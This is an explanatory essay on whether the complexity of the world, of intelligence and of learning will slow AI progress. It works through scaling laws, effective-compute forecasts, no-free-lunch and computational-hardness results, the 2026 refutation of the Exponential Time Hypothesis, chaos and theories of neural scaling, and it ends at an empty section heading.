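# Does the complexity of the world or of intelligence slow AI progress?

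## The question and the background it needs

Over the past decade, developers have trained each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) models with more computing power and better methods, and the models have become more capable. Many forecasters expect these inputs to keep producing similar gains. Critics expect progress to slow. They argue that real problems are messier than the tests on which AI does well, that intelligence has many parts, and that a machine can learn some things only by acting in the world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, leaves open both explosive change over months and slow shifts over decades.

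### How developers make a model

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict how a text continues. Developers start with random parameters and improve them in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next fragment of a large body of text or other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Trillions of these corrections give the network grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction. The error falls roughly as a power of the model's size, the amount of data or the amount of computing, a measured pattern that researchers call a scaling law.

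Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by imitation. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the reasoning behind the good ones more likely. The model practices in training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic score, such as faulty software with tests that a repaired version must pass. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, such as writing a proof, where someone can check the result quickly, cheaply and reliably. Choosing a research direction is mostly not verifiable, since years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Developers also keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them, which is one form of synthetic data (training data that models or simulations produce). According to Genewein and colleagues, these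 later stages have begun to use more computing than pretraining.

Finally, a model can use more computing when it answers. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and pick one, and it may use a search engine or run code along the way. Genewein and colleagues judge that today's models have fairly limited room to improve this way, because their performance levels off relatively soon as computing per answer increases.

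Developers normally freeze a model's parameters once training ends. The model can still consult notes and documents as it works, but it lacks continual learning, the ability to become permanently better through experience, as a new employee would. Models also have low sample efficiency, meaning that they learn little from each example or attempt, so they need far more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

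### The simple scaling forecast

Forecasters often summarise the trend in one quantity, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new method needs half the computing for the same result, a developer who adopts it has in effect doubled the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three factors. Better hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year for six decades. Spending on that hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods or data that reaches the same performance with less computing, adds a factor of about 3. The gains compound, so they multiply:

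1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 times a year. At that rate, growth reaches a factor of 1,000 in three years and 10 billion in ten, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of 4 each year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

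The physical half of this calculation is fairly well supported. Hardware and spending together give growth of 3.75 times a year, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. One sign of slowing comes from *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, where Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If additions kept growing at that pace, total capacity would eventually grow at the same rate, and the forecast would drop from about 11 times a year to 7.5.

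Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on one scale of ability, estimates how much of each model's score comes from its training compute, and attributes the rest to algorithms. Its central estimate for frontier models is about 9× a year, with a range from 3× to 40×. Using that range in the same multiplication gives 11× to 150× a year.

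Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, and they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it needed without each one. Together the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10, while an earlier estimate had put the gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. They conclude that most of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. An older network design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer (the design behind today's models) to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Their largest models were tiny by current standards, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations.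 But if those figures are right, a developer who stops buying chips also loses part of the algorithmic gain, and a fall in spending would slow the trend more than the multiplication suggests.

Effective compute is only an input to ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, a tenfold yearly increase raises ability by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think anything between these two rates is possible. They add that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could make growth faster than exponential, or could lose momentum.

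Because of this gap between input and ability, some forecasters extrapolate a measured output instead. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. At the long-run pace, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24 hours. By early March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

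### Four separate claims, and slow adoption

The objection from complexity bundles together at least four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

One argument is that the world is too complex to model. Weather, living organisms and economies resist exact simulation, and everyday settings have a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common, so a driver or a nurse meets something unusual most days. Genewein and colleagues accept that such limits apply to any intelligence, but point out that these limits reveal little about particular abilities. For example, chess programs play superbly even though no computer will ever play provably perfect chess. Because the limits also apply to people, the world's complexity alone does not show that AI will fall short of human performance.

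Another claim is that intelligence itself is complex. If general intelligence consists of many separate abilities, success at some of them need not bring the rest, and developers will have to build or train each in turn. Critics can point to the jagged capabilities of AI systems, which perform very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods still lack components needed for human-level generality, including continual learning and robust decision-making. The two sides disagree about how many components are missing, and whether developers can add them to current methods or must replace those methods.

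Even if the world is orderly enough and intelligence simple enough, the necessary data may not exist yet. On this view, some knowledge comes only from trying something, watching what happens and trying again. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as is used today, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. Even an AI that did propose a new law of nature would have to wait for experiments, which are limited by the speed of chemical reactions and construction work.

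The remaining claim is about the people and machines doing the research. Research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, tends to fall as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The same decline could slow AI progress even if nothing about the world or intelligence limited it.

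All four claims are about what AI will be able to do, not how quickly people will put existing AI to use. Hospitals, courts and factories may take years to adopt a system that already works, because of habit, law, cost or distrust. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists adoption as an uncertainty separate from the pace of technical advance. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) likewise distinguishes the prediction that AI will soon automate AI research from the prediction that society will change very soon after. A reader can accept the first and doubt the second. Use can also spread without any gain in ability, because lower prices alone attract new users. Slow adoption still matters to the complexity dispute in one way, because developers can train better systems on experience from those already in use.

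### What each side must show

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and pair each with developments that could counter it. AGI is a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence would outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. Most of the bottlenecks apply just as well to progress towards AGI.

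| Bottleneck | How it would slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality training data grow more slowly than developers need | Synthetic data, simulations, reinforcement learning, methods with better sample efficiency |
| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, large building programmes |
| Limits of the neural approach | Large pretrained networks never reach human-level generality, even with further training and tools | New components or a new approach, which weaker AI may help to find |
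| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort, computing or experiments | AI that forms better hypotheses and needs fewer experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data | Large groups of AI systems working together; learning through interaction |
| Evaluation problem | Developers cannot score general ability quickly once it passes the human level | AI that writes tests and assists human judges |
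| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits on AI development | Economic pressure and rivalry between states |

Genewein and colleagues argue that whether a bottleneck matters depends on how well the methods for overcoming it work, and on how that changes with scale. A critic who expects a shortage of training data to slow progress therefore has to show that synthetic data and practice in simulations can't make up for it. Anyone who replies that models can generate their own data must also show that this works where no program can check the answers. Genewein and colleagues note that models can get worse when they train naively on their own output, but can get better when that output is selected or improved first, so the result depends heavily on who or what does the selecting.

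Two of the seven have little to do with complexity. If investors run out of money or governments impose a cap, AI progress will slow, but the slowdown will not be evidence for the critics' account of the world and of intelligence.

### AI in late 2026, and what would count as harder

AI is advancing quickly. Williams reports that time horizons on software tasks have doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019 overall. Williams also reports that AI has found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software this year. In November 2026, a mathematician at the developer Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen faster since late 2024 than before, and Bogaart and colleagues note that Anthropic's newest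 model scored above even that faster trend.

AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this possibility in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Williams's summary, it found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

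AI progress is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from METR's latest round. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

"Harder than scaling suggests" could mean any of three outcomes. In a slower trend, ability keeps rising, but each tenfold increase in effective compute adds less than earlier ones did. In a plateau, more effective compute brings almost no improvement on tasks that still have room for it. In the third outcome, progress stays confined to some fields, so mathematics and programming advance quickly while work that nobody can score automatically lags far behind. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) uses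 a similar scale for its scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

Progress has to be measured against effective compute rather than time. If ability grew more slowly because companies bought fewer chips, the scaling forecast would have been wrong about spending, but the relation between compute and ability could still hold. Growth in new computing capacity has slowed since 2023, while the capability index has risen faster. This is evidence against a slower trend or a plateau so far, at least in the abilities that benchmarks measure. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that progress is confined to some fields, because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear score.

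Measuring AI capabilities is becoming difficult, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 12-hour horizon that Cotra cited in March had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were still hard enough to test the model. Scores on such a test would level off even if ability kept improving.

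## Mathematical limits on learning, planning and prediction

Benchmarks show only what AI has done so far, so some critics argue from mathematics instead. If machines provably cannot learn, plan or predict well enough, no amount of effective compute will help. Mathematicians have proved limits in all three areas. The dispute is mostly about whether the assumptions behind the proofs hold for the problems people want AI to solve.

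### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method beats any other. A search method tries options and uses their scores to choose what to try next, as an engineer might when tuning an engine. If every possible assignment of scores to options is equally likely, a method that heads towards higher scores finds good options no faster than one that heads towards lower scores. Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples. Researchers call these results the no-free-lunch theorems.

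For example, suppose a learner must judge whether a mushroom is edible from three yes-or-no facts about it. Three facts give eight kinds of mushroom, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling each kind edible or poisonous. Once the learner has seen seven kinds, only two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth, so any guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner is therefore right exactly half the time on kinds it has not seen.

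The reply is that real problems have patterns that nearly all possible rules lack, so they are not a random draw from those rules. With 20 facts about each mushroom instead of three, there are 1,048,576 kinds of mushroom and 2^1,048,576 possible rules. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one rule in 2^50,000 has a description even 5% shorter than a complete list of its answers. The regularities that scientists find have descriptions far shorter than that. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives two everyday examples of such patterns: human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural photographs have parts within parts.

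A learner can exploit structure if it starts with suitable assumptions, called an inductive bias. Convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, learn quickly from photographs because they have suitable assumptions built in. Some methods also do better than others on average when the set of problems is restricted in certain ways. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists such "free lunch" results for continuous spaces and for coevolution, in which candidate solutions compete with one another.

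The theorems still rule out learning without any assumptions. A critic could accept everything above and argue that developers have not found the right assumptions for general intelligence. Guerzhoy agrees that they may never find them, but says nobody has proved it. Whether learning works depends on our universe, so an argument that it will fail needs evidence about the universe as well as mathematics. The human brain is also a learner with built-in assumptions, and the theorems apply equally to it.

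### Hard problems and easy cases

Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows so fast. In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities and a fixed starting point, the other 19 can come in 19! orders. Each tour appears twice, once in each direction, so the number of different tours is

19! ÷ 2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶.

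A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need almost two years. For 30 cities it would need about 140 trillion years.

Better methods avoid most of this work. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the best algorithms guaranteed to work take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about a million steps, ignoring smaller factors. But the work still doubles with each added city, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Critics who expect diminishing returns from more computing often have this kind of arithmetic in mind.

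Yet in 2006 William Cook and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that no shorter one exists. Their software tracked the length of the best tour found so far and a lower bound, meaning a length that every tour must equal or exceed. It calculated the bound by solving an easier version of the problem with some requirements left out, then put requirements back until the bound equaled the length of the best tour. That tour then had to be the shortest, even though the software had looked at almost none of the possible tours.

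The two facts are compatible because 2ⁿ is a worst-case guarantee, which must hold for every possible set of distances, including those contrived to defeat the algorithm. Real maps and circuit boards have structure that the software can use, and a typical case may be far easier than the worst one.

Most users don't need the exact answer either. A method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 quickly finds a tour at most 50% longer than the best, provided a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Ordinary rules of thumb usually come within a few per cent of the best. For some problems, though, even getting within a fixed percentage of the best answer is hard in the worst case.

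Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies the argument about exploding numbers of options to everyday decisions. A plan with ten choices at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ versions, and the choices also affect one another. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome, so nobody can write a complete formula for how good each outcome would be. This rules out perfect planning, but language models learn from human text what is relevant, which lets them ignore most options. Heylighen accepts that AI may still come to make better decisions than people.

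Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds to these replies. Hardness results usually describe how the computation needed increases as problems grow without limit. They leave out constant factors, so they do not show how large a problem must be before it becomes impractical. An AI can also accept a good answer instead of the best one, use more hardware or solve an easier problem that serves the same purpose. Branwen also argues that a small advantage in ability can have large effects, as when a slightly stronger competitor wins most of the contracts. This depends on the field, since a slightly better route, for example, saves only a little fuel.

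Computational hardness matters most in problems that people design to be hard. Online encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, and its designers choose numbers that make typical cases hard, as well as the worst ones. An approximate key would not help an AI break the encryption. But planning a delivery round or a laboratory's week rarely involves a problem that someone made hard on purpose.

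### What the 2026 results changed

The best-known question about computational hardness is whether P equals NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes P as the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Most researchers think no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

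The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger guess about one of these problems, 3-SAT. The task is to set n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a specified value. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers have since used this hypothesis to derive hundreds of other hardness results.

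In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it. They found algorithms for 3-SAT whose running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any fixed c it eventually falls below cn. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler 18-page refutation, *An elementary refutation of ETH*. According to Cook (2026), they used ChatGPT extensively for it.

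This weakens any argument that rests on an unproved barrier. People believe in such barriers partly because attempts to break them have failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives such failures as one reason to believe that P ≠ NP, but notes that they are not mathematical evidence. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had survived 27 years of human effort.

The refutation does not make hard problems easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has about 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm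 would overtake older methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. Refining the algorithm further won't make it practical, because Majdoddin also proves that, under a simplified cost model, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain any advantage below about 2^6,000 variables.

The result also doesn't speed up the travelling-salesman problem because, as Fortnow explains, translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for other problems whose solution must form one connected piece. A natural translation uses about n log n variables instead of n. With that many variables, the exponent in the new formula is roughly n √log n × log log n, which is larger than n, so the advantage disappears.

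Most of the older hardness results also survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a 1990 hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the exponent in the running time for 3-SAT may grow more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or any other fixed power below 1. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, while the 1990 hypothesis rules out only fixed powers of n below √n. The difference matters in theory but has no effect on planning delivery routes.

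P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The nearest advance came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written, computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP that concerns arithmetic instead of logic. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. The determinant adds and subtracts certain products of the entries, and the permanent adds them all. A computer can find the determinant in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof rules this out for the permanent if the computer uses only additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proven minimum number of steps is more than polynomial but less than exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

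This limit applies to both people and machines, but only for exact answers. In 2004, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a polynomial-time method for estimating the permanent to any desired accuracy, provided the table has no negative entries.

Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. But we would learn little from a proof about what AI can do in practice. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with software and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. Even if P = NP, the algorithms for solving NP problems could still be too slow to use.

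### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most direct argument against AI from complexity theory in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They try to prove that no practical method can create human-like cognition by learning from data, and conclude that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

Their argument starts with an idealised engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as needed. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that responds acceptably to new situations. The standard is very low, because the program only has to do slightly better than guessing:

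chance of an acceptable response ≥ (acceptable responses ÷ possible responses) + ε.

The margin ε can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their size. The engineer's method can also fail often, as long as its chance of success does not become negligible.

The proof then links this task to another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives pairs of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, with a promise that either some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must find out which is true. Work by Shuichi Hirahara indicates that no efficient method can do this, under standard assumptions related to P ≠ NP. But anyone with a general method for the engineer's task could run it on the pairs and check whether the resulting program beats a coin toss. So if Perfect-vs-Chance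 has no efficient solution, the engineer's task has none either.

Guerzhoy objects that the proof's conclusion is about examples of human behaviour, but its link to Perfect-vs-Chance requires a method that can learn from any data a computer can efficiently generate. That includes data nobody could learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. For arbitrary data, the theorem shows only that some simple functions are too hard to learn, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

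To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human-like behaviour in it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Since the proof uses no fact about human behaviour, every step still holds, and the conclusion becomes that no practical method can learn to classify the photographs. But researchers achieved this in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that a computer cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

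A defender could try to repair the proof by showing that part of human behaviour is unlearnable. For example, people can follow complicated procedures, including ones that scramble information. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually carry out such procedures with pen and paper. If the training data include the intermediate steps, the procedures may be much easier to learn. If someone hides a secret key from the learner, prediction becomes impossible, but that shows little about ordinary human thought. A successful repair would also need to define "human-like" precisely and cover learners whose built-in assumptions suit human behaviour.

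Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claimed proof of impossibility but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, does not prove the opposite. Children show that a physical system can learn human-like behaviour from limited experience. But they start with a brain shaped by evolution, and developers may need a long search to find an equally good starting point. Some philosophers go further and deny that any mathematical model could capture a mind, but that claim does not depend on how long a computation takes.

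### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Chaos puts a different kind of limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they affect the whole system, even though it follows fixed laws. Two almost identical states of the atmosphere can lead to completely different weather a few weeks later. Since no measurement is perfect, every forecast of such a system eventually fails, however intelligent the forecaster is.

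Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If meteorologists make their measurements 1,000 times more accurate, the errors take about ten doublings to return to their old size, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten doublings take 20 days, so the forecast stays useful for about 20 days longer. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than at the start, because each equal gain in forecast length multiplies the required accuracy by the same factor.

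The real atmosphere allows less than this because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a weather system the size of a country may take days to double, while an error in a thundercloud can double in hours or less. The small-scale error then spreads to larger features until it spoils the whole forecast. More accurate measurements mostly remove small-scale errors, which grow back fastest.

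In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that this could put an absolute limit on forecasts. As an illustration, suppose that errors take five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, and that each step down in size takes half as long as the step above it. Even if instruments captured ever smaller features, the total time would be

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days.

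The sum never exceeds ten days, however many steps better instruments add. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the actual limit for forecasting day-to-day weather outside the tropics is about two weeks. They found that measurements ten times more accurate would extend forecasts by up to five days, compared with almost seven under the simple doubling rule.

Other kinds of prediction are still possible in chaotic systems. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather there on a given day next July. A forecaster can also give accurate odds when the outcome is uncertain. And someone who can keep correcting course needs only short forecasts. If errors double every two days and a controller corrects them every day, the errors grow by only about 41% between corrections.

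Societies and living things are harder to predict than the weather for other reasons too. Meteorologists know the equations that govern air, but nobody has comparable equations for an economy or an immune system. These systems also keep producing new technologies, political movements and strains of virus that last year's model had no variables for. People also react to predictions. If investors believe a forecast that a share price will rise next month, they buy today and the price rises early.

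Even a very capable AI therefore could not predict the detailed course of a war or an economy many years ahead. Limits on prediction are also one reason companies test new drugs on patients. An AI would have to work as people do, by estimating probabilities, running experiments and revising plans. But the mathematics of chaos does not prevent it from doing these things better or faster than people.

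### Limits that people share

A limit that applies to every intelligence keeps AI near the human level only if people are already close to that limit. They are close in some fields, such as weather forecasting. Weather services already produce useful forecasts about ten days ahead, so if the limit is two weeks, a perfect forecaster could add only a few days. People are much further from the limit in other fields, such as route planning, where no one could find the shortest tour through 85,900 points without a computer.

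The proofs count against the idea that enough intelligence can achieve anything. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the planet's climate. But AI could have such limits and still be far more capable than any person. To argue that AI will stall near the human level, a critic has to show, field by field, how close people already are to the limit, which takes measurement as well as proof.

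## Why each gain costs more data and computing than the last

Measurements give critics better support than proofs do. The scaling laws that make AI progress predictable also show steeply diminishing returns. To halve the avoidable part of a model's error, developers need a model several times as large and several times as much data, and to halve it again they must increase both by the same factors again.

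### The formula and its revisions

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because nobody can know exactly how someone else's sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

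Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a is about 0.34 and b is about 0.28. Halving the size term therefore takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 8, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computing. Halving them again takes about 8,000 times the original amount.

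Later work lowered the law's estimates of how much data and computing each gain requires. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team had rounded its numbers too much, and its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, so a halving takes roughly 7 times the parameters, 7 times the data and 50 times the computing.

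If the two exponents are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds, developers should enlarge the model and the data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Before 2022 they built models too large for their data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting this cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with larger savings for larger models. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 to 1 is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Companies with many users often train a smaller model on far more text, because smaller models cost less to run. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) gives Meta's Llama models as an example.

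### Complexity as the number of dimensions

Two theories trace the small exponents to the complexity of the data, which would tie the scaling law directly to the critics' claim about the world. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent differences between examples that matter for the task. Photographs of one face may have millions of pixels, but they differ mainly in a few ways, such as angle, lighting and expression.

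On this theory, a network divides the space of possible examples into small regions and uses a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of the regions takes twice as many regions in one dimension, four times as many in two, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight line shrinks with the square of the region's width, and the loss shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the width cuts the loss to a sixteenth. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. Halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is about 6 times as many at d = 10 and about 1,000 times as many at d = 40.

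Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training small networks to imitate functions with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the dimension, d, separately, using the distances between the networks' internal representations of different examples, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. A small image classifier also fit the theory well.

Language did not fit the theory. The best estimate of the exponent in 2020 was 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 inside a small language model. At 90 dimensions, the theory predicts that halving the error takes about 6 million times as many parameters, while an exponent of 0.076 implies about 9,000 times. The 2020 estimate also left out the floor E. A later estimate that included it was 0.35, which implies a dimension of only 11 or 12, even further from the measured value.

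Sharma and Kaplan did expect an error in this direction, because 4/d is their exponent for data without special structure, and structure makes learning easier. In one experiment, they added together two or three functions of three inputs each. The combined data had six or nine dimensions, but the networks improved as fast as if there were only three, because they could learn each function separately. So a world with very many parts need not be very hard to learn, provided the parts are largely independent. The theory explains how complicated data could produce a small exponent, but it can't yet predict the exponent for language.

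### Complexity as a long tail of skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain the same pattern by how often a model needs each skill. They suppose that prediction depends on a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact. A model learns the most frequently used ones first, because they reduce its loss the most. The remaining skills are each rarely needed, but there are so many that together they account for most of the error that is left.

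Suppose the error from skills a model hasn't learned falls as n^−0.5, where n is the number of skills it has learned. Halving that error then takes four times as many skills. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the model must also be four times as large. Under this rule, the nth most common skill has a frequency proportional to n^−1.5, so the rarest skill in the larger set is 4^1.5 = 8 times as rare as the rarest in the smaller one. The developer therefore needs eight times as much data to collect enough examples of it.

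Michaud and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, after a period of no progress, but the average error fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times. Halving the error took about 5 times as many training steps, while the theory predicted 11 times as many. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how efficient training is, and proposes an alternative in which learning one skill sets off learning the next.

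The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by a very small model and grouped those that seemed to use the same parts of the network. If each group represents a skill and the groups are ranked from largest to smallest, the theory predicts that group size is proportional to rank to the power −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That range includes the predicted value, but also many others. On the artificial task, where they knew the right answer was −1.4, the grouping method gave about −1.1. Most individual predictions also improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

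Some later findings do fit the picture. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes how researchers split a language model's average loss by type of example and found breakthroughs that weren't visible in the average. It also describes evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

If the theory is roughly right, rare skills take so much data and computing to learn mainly because ordinary text contains so few examples of them. A model that needs 1,000 examples of something that comes up once in a billion tokens must train on a trillion tokens. A developer who adds those 1,000 examples to the training data avoids nearly all of that training. But the developer must know the skill is missing and be able to find or generate examples of it, so this helps much less with situations that nobody anticipated.

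### Ord's case against scaling

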